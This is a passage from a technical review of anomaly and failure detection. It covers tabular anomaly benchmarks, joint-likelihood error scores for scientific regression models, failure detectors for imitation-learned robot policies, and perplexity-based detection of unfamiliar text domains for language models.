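Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordinary tables with mixed kinds of features. Genomic data can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features of the same kind, which makes them more like images. The benchmark contains no such raw data. Biologists usually condense these data before analysis, for example by summarising more than 25,000 genes as sets with a shared function. A likelihood computed after this step might work well, but it would need to be tested separately.

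Results on the ten image and text datasets vary widely. According to *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), the features come from networks such as ResNet for images and transformer encoders for text. The likelihood beat all six competing deep methods on nine of the ten datasets, but its AUROC was only 0.5842 on SVHN and 0.6194 on Amazon reviews. The SVHN task is to find unusual digits among house numbers, which is much harder than telling house numbers from animals. On IMDB film reviews, the one dataset where the likelihood did not come first, its AUROC was 0.5013 and the best competing method reached 0.5398. None of these results counts as a failure under the relative definition, but an AUROC of 0.5013 is too close to chance for the detector to be useful as an alarm.

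Users would also find it hard to choose the model's settings as Kim and colleagues did. For each detector, they tried several combinations and kept the one with the highest AUROC averaged over the 47 tables. Calculating that average requires labelled anomalies, which a user setting up a new detector usually lacks. However, the flow is less sensitive to its settings than the other deep detectors. Choosing the best settings separately for each table raised its mean AUROC by only 0.0116, to 0.8691, while DRL's rose by 0.0233, to 0.8596. A user could copy the published settings, but their performance on a table outside the benchmark is uncertain.

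One way to avoid the choice is to train a density model once and reuse it on every table. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, trained a transformer called ICED on artificial tables whose exact densities they knew. Given a new table, ICED estimates the log-density of any row, up to an unknown constant, without further training or tuning. The constant does not affect the ranking of rows within a table, but it makes scores from different tables incomparable, so a threshold chosen for one table cannot be reused on another. Marszałek and colleagues report that ICED is competitive with specialised anomaly detectors. Its training tables had between 2 and 50 features, so the method does not yet cover high-dimensional tables.

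How well the flow appears to perform also depends on which detectors it is compared with. Kim and colleagues left out one of the oldest, which scores a row by its average distance to the nearest training rows. Bershtman and Cohen tested this detector on the same 47 datasets and got a mean AUROC of 0.851 with clean training data, almost the same as the flow's 0.8575. They used 70% of the normal rows for training and did not tune the detectors on the benchmark, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the flow may have little advantage over a method that needs no neural network.

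Both figures are for training data with every anomaly removed. When Bershtman and Cohen left anomalies in at their natural rate, the nearest-neighbour detector fell to 0.739 and the local outlier factor from 0.829 to 0.654, while the isolation forest fell only from 0.796 to 0.764. Kim and colleagues tested the flow with contaminated data on just three tables. Raising anomalies from 1% to 5% of the number of normal training rows lowered its AUROC by between 0.019 and 0.041. The loss is modest, but three tables are too few to show whether the flow would keep its lead on the other 44.

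## Predicting errors in scientific models

A scientist who uses a neural network to forecast humidity or fluid flow needs to know whether the prediction is wrong, whereas an anomaly detector for tables only has to flag unusual rows. Such networks are regression models, which output quantities instead of class labels. Many of them replace slow numerical solvers for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) warns that these networks may fail catastrophically on inputs whose energy lies in frequencies that the training data barely covered, even if their results on familiar data look excellent.

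Nobody knows the correct answer when the network is in use, so a warning has to be based on the input and the prediction. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, propose scoring the two together.

### The joint likelihood of input and prediction

They train a diffusion model on pairs $(x,y)$ of inputs and correct outputs, treating each pair as one large input. The regression model plays no part in this training. For a new input $x$, the regression model makes a prediction $y_{\text{pred}}$, and the diffusion model computes the log-likelihood of the pair from its probability-flow equation. This score has two parts:

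$$\log p(x,y_{\text{pred}})=\log p(x)+\log p(y_{\text{pred}}\mid x)$$

The term $\log p(x)$ is the ordinary likelihood score. It helps predict errors because networks tend to make larger errors where they had few training examples. When Raonic and colleagues trained small networks on one-dimensional functions with ten times as many positive inputs as negative ones, the errors on positive inputs were 3 to 10 times smaller.

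The term $\log p(y_{\text{pred}}\mid x)$ measures how plausible the prediction is as an output for that input. In another example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct output is a slow wave for negative inputs and a very fast one for positive inputs. The network learns only the slow wave and predicts roughly zero for the fast one. The diffusion model concentrates its density around the slow wave and spreads it over the whole range of the fast one. If its band around the slow wave has a standard deviation of 0.05, a correct prediction there has a conditional density of about 8, while a prediction of zero on the fast side has a density of about 0.32. The input likelihood is the same everywhere, so the joint score is 3.2 nats lower for the prediction on the fast side.

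A plausible prediction can still be wrong. If the correct output for some input is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, a network that always predicts +1 will score well on plausibility but be wrong half the time.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, also argue that a full account of uncertainty needs the joint distribution. In their image experiment, multiplying a classifier's confidence by the true input density gave a much better score for choosing which predictions to reject. However, no real system has the true density, so this is the gain from an ideal model. They also acknowledge that a joint score does not show where the uncertainty comes from. An operator who sees a low score cannot tell whether the input is rare or the prediction is implausible.

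### The bound linking error to likelihood

Raonic and colleagues motivate the score with a heuristic bound. Suppose the loss $\ell$, such as the absolute error, averages at most a small number $\varepsilon$ over the training distribution. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ is then at most $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$, at least 90% of pairs have a loss of 0.1 or less.

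If the density is never above 1, the loss multiplied by the density is also at most $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ for these pairs. Dividing by the density and taking logarithms gives $\log\ell\le\alpha\log\varepsilon-\log p(x,y)$. The correct output $y$ is unknown in practice, so the last step replaces it with the prediction. This adds only a small error if the log-density changes gradually with $y$:

$$\log\ell\;\le\;\alpha\log\varepsilon-\log p(x,y_{\text{pred}})+\text{small error}$$

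The upper limit on the error falls as the joint likelihood rises. A prediction with a low likelihood may still be accurate, because a high upper limit allows for large errors but doesn't imply them.

The derivation supports the score less than it appears to. Markov's inequality already limits the loss to $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ for the same pairs, whatever their density, and dividing by a density below 1 can only loosen that limit. In the example above, dividing by a density of 0.5 raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.2. The 90% refers to pairs from the training distribution, so the bound gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. The density is also not always below 1, since the log-likelihoods in the wave experiment are well above zero.

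If the average loss over the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, the average loss in a region containing a share $m$ of that distribution is at most $\varepsilon/m$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.1 for a region with 10% of the data and 10 for a region with 0.1%. This is a reason to expect larger errors where data are scarce, but the bound depends on the probability of a whole region, which the density at one point does not determine. Raonic and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail in practice and rely on experiments to show that the score works.

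### From the score to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the regression model and the diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs.
2. Score a few training samples, 32 in the wave experiment, and compute the median and standard deviation of their scores.
3. Set the boundary 1.5 standard deviations below the median.
4. For each new input, make a prediction, score the pair, and reject the prediction if the score is below the boundary.

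If the scores followed a bell curve, this boundary would reject about 7% of familiar inputs.

To test decisions to accept or reject predictions, Raonic and colleagues call an error large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on the calibration samples. Plotting error against score then gives four outcomes. Accepting a prediction with a small error and rejecting one with a large error are correct decisions. The harmful outcomes are accepting a large error, which may pass unnoticed into a forecast or a treatment plan, and rejecting a good prediction, which wastes a human expert's time or computing time on a slower solver. They consider it acceptable to reject some good predictions in order to let fewer large errors through.

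The table gives each outcome as a share of all test samples. The paper's "false positive rate" is therefore the share of all samples that had large errors and were accepted, so it also depends on how common large errors are.

| Experiment | Correct decisions | Large errors accepted | Good predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, trained on one type | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
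| Fluid flow, trained on three types | 94.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain tumours | 74.3% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

### Waves

In the wave experiment, the network receives the initial shape of a wave on a square and predicts its shape at a later time. The initial shapes are sums of waves with random strengths. Two parameters control how many frequencies each shape contains and how quickly the finer waves fade. The network trained on 1,000 examples, and the test used wider ranges of both parameters. Shapes with strong fine waves had the largest errors and the lowest scores.

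Several further tests changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Training length.** The diffusion model trained for 500 passes through the data. Its median log-likelihood stayed near zero for the first 150 and then rose over the next 250. The clear relation between score and error appeared only late in training, but the results after 400 and 500 passes were almost identical.
- **Calibration size.** With only 4 calibration samples, the boundary rejected many test samples. It became more stable with 32 and 128.
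- **Regression architecture.** The same diffusion model also worked with three other regression networks, giving low scores to their large errors. But the network called C-FNO had higher scores than two of its rivals and also higher errors, so the score cannot be used to choose between regression models.
- **Position of the boundary.** Moving it to 1 standard deviation below the median cut the large errors accepted to 1.9% of samples but raised the good predictions rejected to 15.4%. At 2 standard deviations, the figures were 6.9% and 6.6%.

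The log-likelihood calculation is surprisingly crude, since the solver covers the whole path from data to noise in a single step with four internal stages. Reducing the number of random vectors from 32 to 2 left the AUROC for separating predictions with small errors from those with large errors at about 0.94, and cut the time per sample from 0.21 to 0.02 seconds. The result may be a poor estimate of the diffusion model's true log-likelihood, but it evidently ranks predictions well enough for this task.

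### Fluid flows

The next experiments used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One network trained on 18,000 simulations of three types of flow, which started from sine waves, Gaussian vortices or shear layers (neighbouring streams moving at different speeds). It was then tested on these and three other types. The score for these flows averages the joint log-likelihoods of two predictions, one made in a single step and the other in a series of shorter steps. In a separate test, a score based only on the series of shorter steps had failed to flag some predictions with relative errors above 20%.

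The network predicted flows from sine waves badly, even though it had trained on them. Raonic and colleagues explain that this type needs far more training examples than the others. These flows also received the highest input likelihoods, which accurately reflected their familiarity but were misleading about the size of the error. Decisions based on the input likelihood alone were correct for 40.4% of samples and accepted large errors in 18.7%, compared with 94.7% and 0.9% for the joint score. Four other scores computed from the diffusion path of the input alone gave correct decisions for less than half of the samples.

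This is the strongest evidence for including the prediction, but the test favored the joint score in one respect. Raonic and colleagues set the boundary using only vortices and shear layers, and left out the sine-wave flows because the model's errors on them were so large. Random samples from the full training set would have included the low scores of those flows, which would probably have lowered the boundary and let more errors through. An operator therefore has to check for parts of the training data that the model never learned well.

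### Humidity

A network trained on South American data from 2016 to 2021 predicted humidity 12 hours ahead. It was tested on 2023 data from South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia. The joint score rejected all of the African and Asian samples and most of the Australian ones, and the network's errors were larger in all three regions than in South America.

A detector that only recognised South America would have done almost as well, because region and error were closely related. The tests within a single training distribution are more informative. For the wave equation and one type of fluid flow, Raonic and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the errors and scores of 64 training samples. The curve gave usable error estimates for other samples from the same distribution, so the score carries some information beyond where the data came from. The method can also estimate errors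 on unfamiliar data, but only if someone supplies correct answers for about 64 samples of it.

### Other scores from the same diffusion model

A diffusion model can provide several scores besides likelihood. Heng and colleagues had already used the curvature of the path from data to noise to detect unfamiliar images. Raonic and colleagues applied this and similar scores to the joint model of inputs and outputs. The table gives AUROCs for the joint likelihood, the curvature, and the summed size of the directions the network outputs along the path.

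| Experiment | Joint likelihood | Curvature | Summed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.946 |
| Fluid flow, one type | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, three types | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.891 |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Brain tumours | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.782 |

The likelihood has the best average, mainly because of the experiment on mixed fluid flows. Without that experiment, the three averages range from 0.929 to 0.934. Modelling the output together with the input therefore seems to matter more than the choice of score.

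On the wave equation, the joint likelihood also beat two methods that switch off random parts of the regression network and measure how much its predictions vary. The joint likelihood had an AUROC of 0.955, while the two methods reached at best 0.642 and 0.816 with a network trained for this purpose. However, the joint likelihood requires a second network, which for the wave equation was about as large as the regression model.

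### Class labels and tumour masks

The likelihood inversion seen with images can recur when the output is simple. To apply the method to CIFAR-10, Raonic and colleagues added the class label to each picture as a fourth channel, with the same value at every pixel. When that channel held the classifier's predicted label, house numbers (SVHN) received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the class the classifier predicted most accurately had the lowest likelihood.

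They fixed this by drawing each pixel of the label channel at random from the classifier's probabilities, so the channel is nearly uniform when the classifier is confident and noisy when it is uncertain. Trucks, which were rare in the training set, then had the lowest accuracy and a low likelihood, and accuracy rose roughly in line with likelihood across the ten classes. House numbers no longer scored higher overall, but the two sets' scores still overlapped. Much of the signal may come from the network that controls the noise, as it may in Kim and Yoon's method, which adds noise according to an encoder's similarity score. The experiment does not show how much information the likelihood adds beyond the classifier's confidence.

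The problem was more dangerous in brain imaging, where a network trained on 190 patients with high-grade tumours had to mark the tumour pixels in slices of magnetic resonance scans. An ordinary diffusion model assigned the highest joint likelihoods mostly to predictions with large errors, often blank masks for slices that contained a tumour. A blank mask is a simple image, so the model gave it a high density. Raonic and colleagues reversed this by replacing the background with faint noise while training the diffusion model. This fix requires knowing in advance which pixels are irrelevant.

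Even with the noise, the tumour results were the weakest of the five experiments. The test covered new patients with high-grade tumours, patients with low-grade tumours, a different type of scan and slices from the side. On the familiar type of scan, the score accepted large errors in only 0.3% of cases but rejected good predictions in 32.2%. On the different type of scan, it accepted large errors in 14.3%. It rejected only 74.3% of complete failures, such as predictions that missed the tumour entirely.

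The boundary for these results was 0.25 standard deviations below the median. Raising it to the median caught 82.7% of complete failures but lowered the share of correct decisions from 74.3% to 65.9%. Raonic and colleagues chose 0.25 after comparing results on the test scans, so performance at a new hospital could be worse.

### Molecules and record weather

Input likelihood can still predict errors if unfamiliar inputs are also the hard ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the three-dimensional structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. They trained a separate network to predict how strongly the molecules bind. Across eight datasets, including several protein families left out of training, each dataset's median log-likelihood had a correlation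 of −0.880 with the network's average error on that dataset.

That correlation rests on eight points and leaves out a ninth dataset, of enzymes called carbonic anhydrases. These enzymes had simpler structures than the training data and received higher likelihoods, although the model had never seen the family. Graber and colleagues added 18 statistics of the diffusion path and detected the enzymes as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.951. However, their classifier learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar structures. On a family of transporter proteins, it reached an AUROC of only 0.639, while a detector using the binding network's features reached 0.919.

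They also offer a bound on the error, but it assumes that the error never exceeds a limit that rises as the likelihood falls. An operator would have to establish that relation for each new kind of data before relying on the bound.

In climate modelling, a likelihood may not identify extreme events. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports log-likelihoods for surface temperatures over Antarctica. During the heatwave of March 2022, the temperature rose 39°C above normal, but the log-likelihood was typical for the time of year. Across the whole record, more extreme temperatures did not have lower likelihoods. Summer states had higher likelihoods than winter ones, probably because temperatures vary less in summer.

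Forecasters had predicted that heatwave well, so an alarm that did respond to extreme temperatures would have wrongly signalled forecast error. Similarly, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes did better than physics-based models on record-breaking heat. *Beyond the record* (2026) warns that even a flawless forecast of the average looks too low when researchers check it only against the extremes that occurred. A likelihood alarm tested only on such events could therefore appear to predict a model fault that actually results from how researchers chose the events.

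### Error signals without a likelihood

In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained one diffusion model to run simulations both forwards and backwards in time. The model predicts several steps ahead, then predicts back to the starting point. The distance between this result and the true starting point is used to estimate the unknown error in the forward prediction. In simulations of electrically conducting fluids, the rank correlation between this distance and the true error was 0.91 to 0.98 when comparing simulations after the same number of steps, and averaged 0.69 within a simulation. After calibration on training data, the estimated error was within a factor of 1.14 of the true error in 68% of cases.

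The signal also separated an unfamiliar vortex from familiar flows with an AUROC of 0.98, while scores based on the spread of repeated predictions ranked them the wrong way round. The round trip can miss an error if the backward run happens to cancel it. Scheinker therefore assumes that each backward step shrinks the distance between two states to no less than a fraction $\mu$ of its previous value, and proves that

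$$\sqrt{E_i}\le\sqrt2\,\mu^{-i}\left(\sqrt{C_i}+\delta_i\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the backward model's own error when it starts from the correct final state. After ten steps, the factor in front of the bracket is about 4 if $\mu=0.9$ but about 1,450 if $\mu=0.5$. Unlike the bound on joint likelihood, this one applies to an individual prediction, but only if $\mu$ and $\delta_i$ hold for the input in question. Scheinker suggests estimating them beforehand, which again relies on data resembling those the model will meet.

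When scientists know the governing equation, they can also put the prediction into it and measure the residual, which is the difference between the two sides. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) lists residuals among the established reliability tools, along with certified error bounds, and *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) cites several methods for computing rigorous bounds for neural networks. These checks suit waves and fluid flows. A learned score is more useful for a tumour mask, which has no governing equation, or for a humidity forecast made without wind or temperature, which the equations need.

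## Detecting failures of robot policies

No governing equation exists for checking how a robot folds a towel, and any warning must come while the robot is still moving. The program that controls such a robot, called a policy, takes in the latest camera images and joint positions and outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the policy then outputs a new one based on new images. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy on recordings of people doing the task successfully. The policy is often a diffusion model or a flow, both of which turn random noise into actions.

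These recordings contain few failures, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a task may go wrong. One policy that was meant to place a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped it too early or too late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats failure as a kind of unfamiliarity. Its detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. It computes a score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit.

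### One flow, two scores

An observation $O$ combines image features with the robot's own state. It has 274 values in three of the four simulated tasks, and 6,732 in a task where a real robot cleans up a spill. Xu and colleagues train a continuous flow $f$ that maps observations to Gaussian noise $Z$. As with diffusion models, the log-density of an observation is the sum of the log-density of its noise, which is $-\tfrac12\|Z\|^2$ plus a constant, and the integral of the divergence along the path. The first score, lopO, is this sum, and they treat a low value as a sign of failure. The second, logpZO, is $\|Z\|^2$ alone, and they treat a high value as a sign of failure. They expected logpZO to do better because it leaves out the divergence integral, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The concern is reasonable, since Jagwani's group found large errors with only 26 dimensions. But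 leaving out the integral also discards information. When Nalisnick's group used only the noise from Glow, their test missed handwritten digits that the full likelihood caught.

In practice, logpZO takes a single step, $Z=O+f(O,0)$, instead of following the flow all the way to the noise. During training, the network is given a mixture of an observation and random noise, and learns to predict the difference $Z-O$. At the start of the path the mixture contains no noise, so if the noise was drawn independently of the observation, the best prediction is the average difference, $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give $Z=0$ for every familiar observation, however common or rare. The score measures how far the network's prediction is from $-O$, so it is closer to a prediction error than to a density.

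One of the competing scores, random network distillation (RND), works this way by design. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and uses the copying error as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, under normal conditions and after moving a camera up 10 cm during the run. They measured accuracy as the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. They also used a weighted version of this measure. Across the four tasks, two conditions and two measures, the logpZO score came first in 10 of 16 comparisons and in the top three in 12. RND also made the top three in 12 but came first in 4. On real two-armed robots, logpZO came first in 5 of 12 comparisons, more than any other score, and in the top three in 10.

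logpZO did better than lopO overall, as expected, but these counts do not show that the divergence integral was the reason. The best score in each setting had an average accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on hardware. An operator would probably do somewhat worse, because they have to choose one score in advance.

logpZO had a clearer advantage in speed. In simulation, it was among the three fastest detectors in seven of eight conditions, and on hardware it raised alarms well before a successful run would normally have ended. It took about 0.04 seconds per time step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, a method for detecting erratic behaviour presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). STAC was slower because it sampled 256 action chunks at each step to check whether the policy's planned actions kept changing.

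The score often jumped at a visible event, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or both arms dropping a hammer. But Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could miss a badly folded towel if the arms moved normally.

### A limit for every moment

Scores rise and fall during a normal run, so a single limit may be too strict at one moment and too loose at another. FAIL-Detect sets a separate limit for each moment using conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate:

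1. Split a set of successful calibration runs into two groups. From the first, compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $s_t$ at each moment $t$.
2. For each run in the second group, find its largest excess over the average at any moment, measured in units of $s_t$.
3. Choose $h$ so that about 95% of these largest excesses fall below it.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score exceeds $\mu_t+h\,s_t$.

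For example, suppose $h=1.8$. If the average is 10 and the spread is 2 when the robot reaches for an object, the limit is 13.6. If the average is 30 and the spread is 5 when it lifts the object, the limit is 39. A score of 20 therefore triggers an alarm during reaching but not during lifting.

The second step uses the largest excess because every check in a run can raise a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. The conformal limits hold the false alarm rate for the whole run at 5%.

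This guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the $n$ runs in the second group, its largest excess is equally likely to take any place among the $n+1$ values, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most $1/(n+1)$. A 5% guarantee with a finite limit therefore needs at least 19 runs in the second group. The simulations had more than enough, but several of the hardware tests had between 12 and 18. With 12 runs, even a limit at the largest observed excess guarantees only that a new successful run has at most a 7.7% chance of exceeding it.

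The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs, but it doesn't ensure a minimum detection rate. If failures are rare, most alarms may still be false. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, because a run with a new towel or a moved camera isn't equally likely to take each rank. Agia lists distribution shift among the problems policies face in deployment, so an operator can't treat such changes as exceptions.

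*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem that arises in long tasks. A successful run ends when the task is done, but a failing run often continues until a time limit. Beyond the length of the longest successful run, there are no real data for setting a score threshold, and the usual software fills the gap by repeating each run's final score.

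### Unfamiliar scenes that end in success

The hardware tests show that an unfamiliar scene is only weak evidence of failure. In one task, two arms fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. Xu and colleagues made the scene unfamiliar by crumpling the towel at the start and putting a blue spatula beside it, neither of which appeared in the training data. The policy still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs, compared with 96% under normal conditions.

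In the other task, one arm lifts a fallen cup while the other wipes up the spill. The training data contained only white and grey towels, and the unfamiliar version used a green one. A flow policy succeeded in 76% of 50 runs and a diffusion policy in 52%. A detector that always recognised the green towel would have raised an alarm in every run, and with the flow policy about three-quarters of those alarms would have been false.

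Something close to this happened with the real detectors. When Xu and colleagues set the limits using successful runs under normal conditions, most scores did worse on the unfamiliar hardware tests, and some flagged every successful run. Limits calibrated on successes in the new setting worked better, but an operator would need to collect such runs after every change. (In simulation, the original limits still worked after the camera moved.)

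Xu and colleagues reply that the successful runs in unfamiliar scenes were often slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. This may be fair if the robot works near people. But if the owner only wants a spill cleaned up, an alarm that stops a slow but successful robot is a mistake.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method that flags anomalies with a conformal threshold, then uses a model that interprets images and text to discard the harmless ones.

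### Requiring uncertain actions as well

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation (RND) on the image features that the policy uses.

FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many action chunks for the same observation, sorting the planned positions into bins and computing their entropy. Römer and colleagues call this action-chunk entropy (ACE). They prefer entropy to variance because a policy may have several good options. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large, but the samples fill only a few bins and the entropy stays fairly low. FIPER sums both scores over a short window of recent steps,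 since a policy can often recover from one strange image.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The table gives accuracy (again the average of the two rates) and detection time (as a fraction of the longest allowed run). The logpZO detection time for pushing a T-shape is in brackets because logpZO separated successes from failures poorly on that task.

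| Task | logpZO accuracy | ACE accuracy | FIPER accuracy | logpZO time | FIPER time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | (0.26) | 0.32 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

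FIPER was more accurate than logpZO on four of the five tasks. Most of its advantage over ACE alone came from the chair task, where logpZO was already accurate. On the other four tasks, adding the check for unfamiliar observations to ACE raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

Requiring both signs cannot produce more false alarms than using either sign alone, because the combined alarm only goes off when both signs do. If conformal limits keep the false alarm rate of either sign below 5%, the combined rate is also below 5%. The results in the table, however, come from a simpler limit, set separately at each moment, which has no such guarantee for the whole run. It detected 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The conformal band detected 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs, with an average detection time of 0.47. That 16% is still above the 1% to 10% that Römer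 and colleagues aimed for, probably in part because the tests included successful runs in unfamiliar scenes.

With the simpler limits, raising an alarm on either warning sign caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. That might suit a robot that could injure someone, if people can tolerate the constant stops.

### Reading the action sequence

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks only at the actions the policy has already produced, not at the observations. It measures how much consecutive action chunks differ where they overlap in time. It also measures the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small network combines these two numbers with the time elapsed and a description of the task to estimate the probability of failure.

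Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.738 on four sets of tasks new to the detector, compared with 0.609 for logpZO. But ActProbe learns from labelled failures as well as successes, while FAIL-Detect was designed to avoid training on failures. The comparison also does not directly test the original logpZO score, because Huang and colleagues describe fitting their version to action sequences, whereas the original uses observations.

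A version of STAC that compares single action chunks allows a fairer comparison with logpZO, because neither method needs examples of failures. On the three sets of new tasks where this version applies, its average AUROC was 0.683, against 0.637 for logpZO. On familiar tasks, logpZO did better, with 0.716 against 0.697. Detecting changes of plan may therefore carry over to new tasks better than relying on a learned model of normal behaviour.

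### Reading the geometry of the flow

Rao and colleagues take their signal from inside the policy, while it turns noise into an action. A flow policy does this in several steps, each with a velocity $v_i$. If only one action fits the observation, an ideal flow heads straight for it at constant speed. If several actions are plausible, the average target shifts as the path develops, and the path bends. Their score, accel, adds up the changes in velocity over $p$ steps and divides by the average speed $\bar v$:

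$$\text{accel}=\frac{1}{\bar v}\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}\|v_{i+1}-v_i\|$$

The score is 0 when the two velocities are equal and about 1.41 when they have the same size but are at right angles. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score needs no further training or sampling. Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the score's rank correlation with the spread of repeatedly sampled actions ranged from 0.38 to 0.83.

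Rao and colleagues add up how far accel exceeds its normal level over time, ignoring small fluctuations, and raise an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit. They use the same procedure for all the detectors. The table gives detection rates at a target false alarm rate of 10%, both averaged over eight simulated settings and one real robot, and for the real robot alone.

| Detector | Signal | Average of nine settings | Real robot |
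|---|---|---|---|
| accel | Bending of the path | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| ACE | Entropy of sampled actions | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and ACE | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar observations | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | 0.45 | 0.85 |

In this comparison, logpZO and RND were trained on only 32 successful runs in simulation and 5 on the real robot. Xu and colleagues had trained their scores on all the demonstrations used for the policy, so logpZO might do better with more data. It still came second among these five detectors on the real robot.

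The accel score can also show where a problem is. When someone covered the left wrist camera of a two-armed robot, the left arm's alarm went off after 1.2 seconds and the right arm's only after 16.5 seconds. But accel misses confident mistakes. One policy misinterpreted its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one, and the score stayed low throughout.

### What a density score adds

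An observation score can help when a policy acts confidently in an unfamiliar scene, because the actions then give no warning. FIPER would not raise an alarm in that case, since it requires both an unfamiliar observation and uncertain actions. An observation score might not catch the burner mistake either, because a kitchen with one burner on may look normal.

Combining signals has had mixed results. Adding unfamiliarity to ACE helped mainly on the chair task in tests by Römer and colleagues, and did not help on average in tests by Rao and colleagues. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores recent observations and actions together, much as Raonic's group scored inputs with predictions. Joint scoring could catch an action that is ordinary in itself but wrong for the scene.

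The unfamiliarity signal also does not have to be a density. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, RND had almost the same average results as logpZO, which uses a single step and is itself closer to a prediction error than to a density. These experiments therefore support learning what successful runs look like, but they give much weaker support to computing the full likelihood, as lopO tries to do.

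## Recognising text from an unfamiliar domain

Language models, unlike diffusion models, give exact probabilities, but an operator still needs to know whether those probabilities reveal that a document comes from an unfamiliar domain. Engineers usually start with a base model trained on a large part of the web, then fine-tune it by training it further on one domain, such as news reports or legal documents. A document from another domain may still resemble the ordinary English in the web data, so the fine-tuned model may not give it a low probability.

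### Perplexity of summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news articles and a system that translates English into French. Models of this type assign a probability to their output given the input, but not to the input itself. The warning score is therefore the perplexity of the summary or translation, and a high value counts as a sign of unfamiliar input.

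For the summariser, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.909 for detecting Reddit stories but only 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries thus tended to have slightly lower perplexity than the BBC ones. The summariser often wrongly summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict, so a useless summary can have low perplexity. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles only to 0.497.

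The translation system did worse, with an AUROC of 0.363 on medical text and 0.343 on text about information technology (IT). The IT translations scored 0.588 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.674 for translations of familiar sentences, so the system was more confident on text that it translated less well.

### Distances between embeddings

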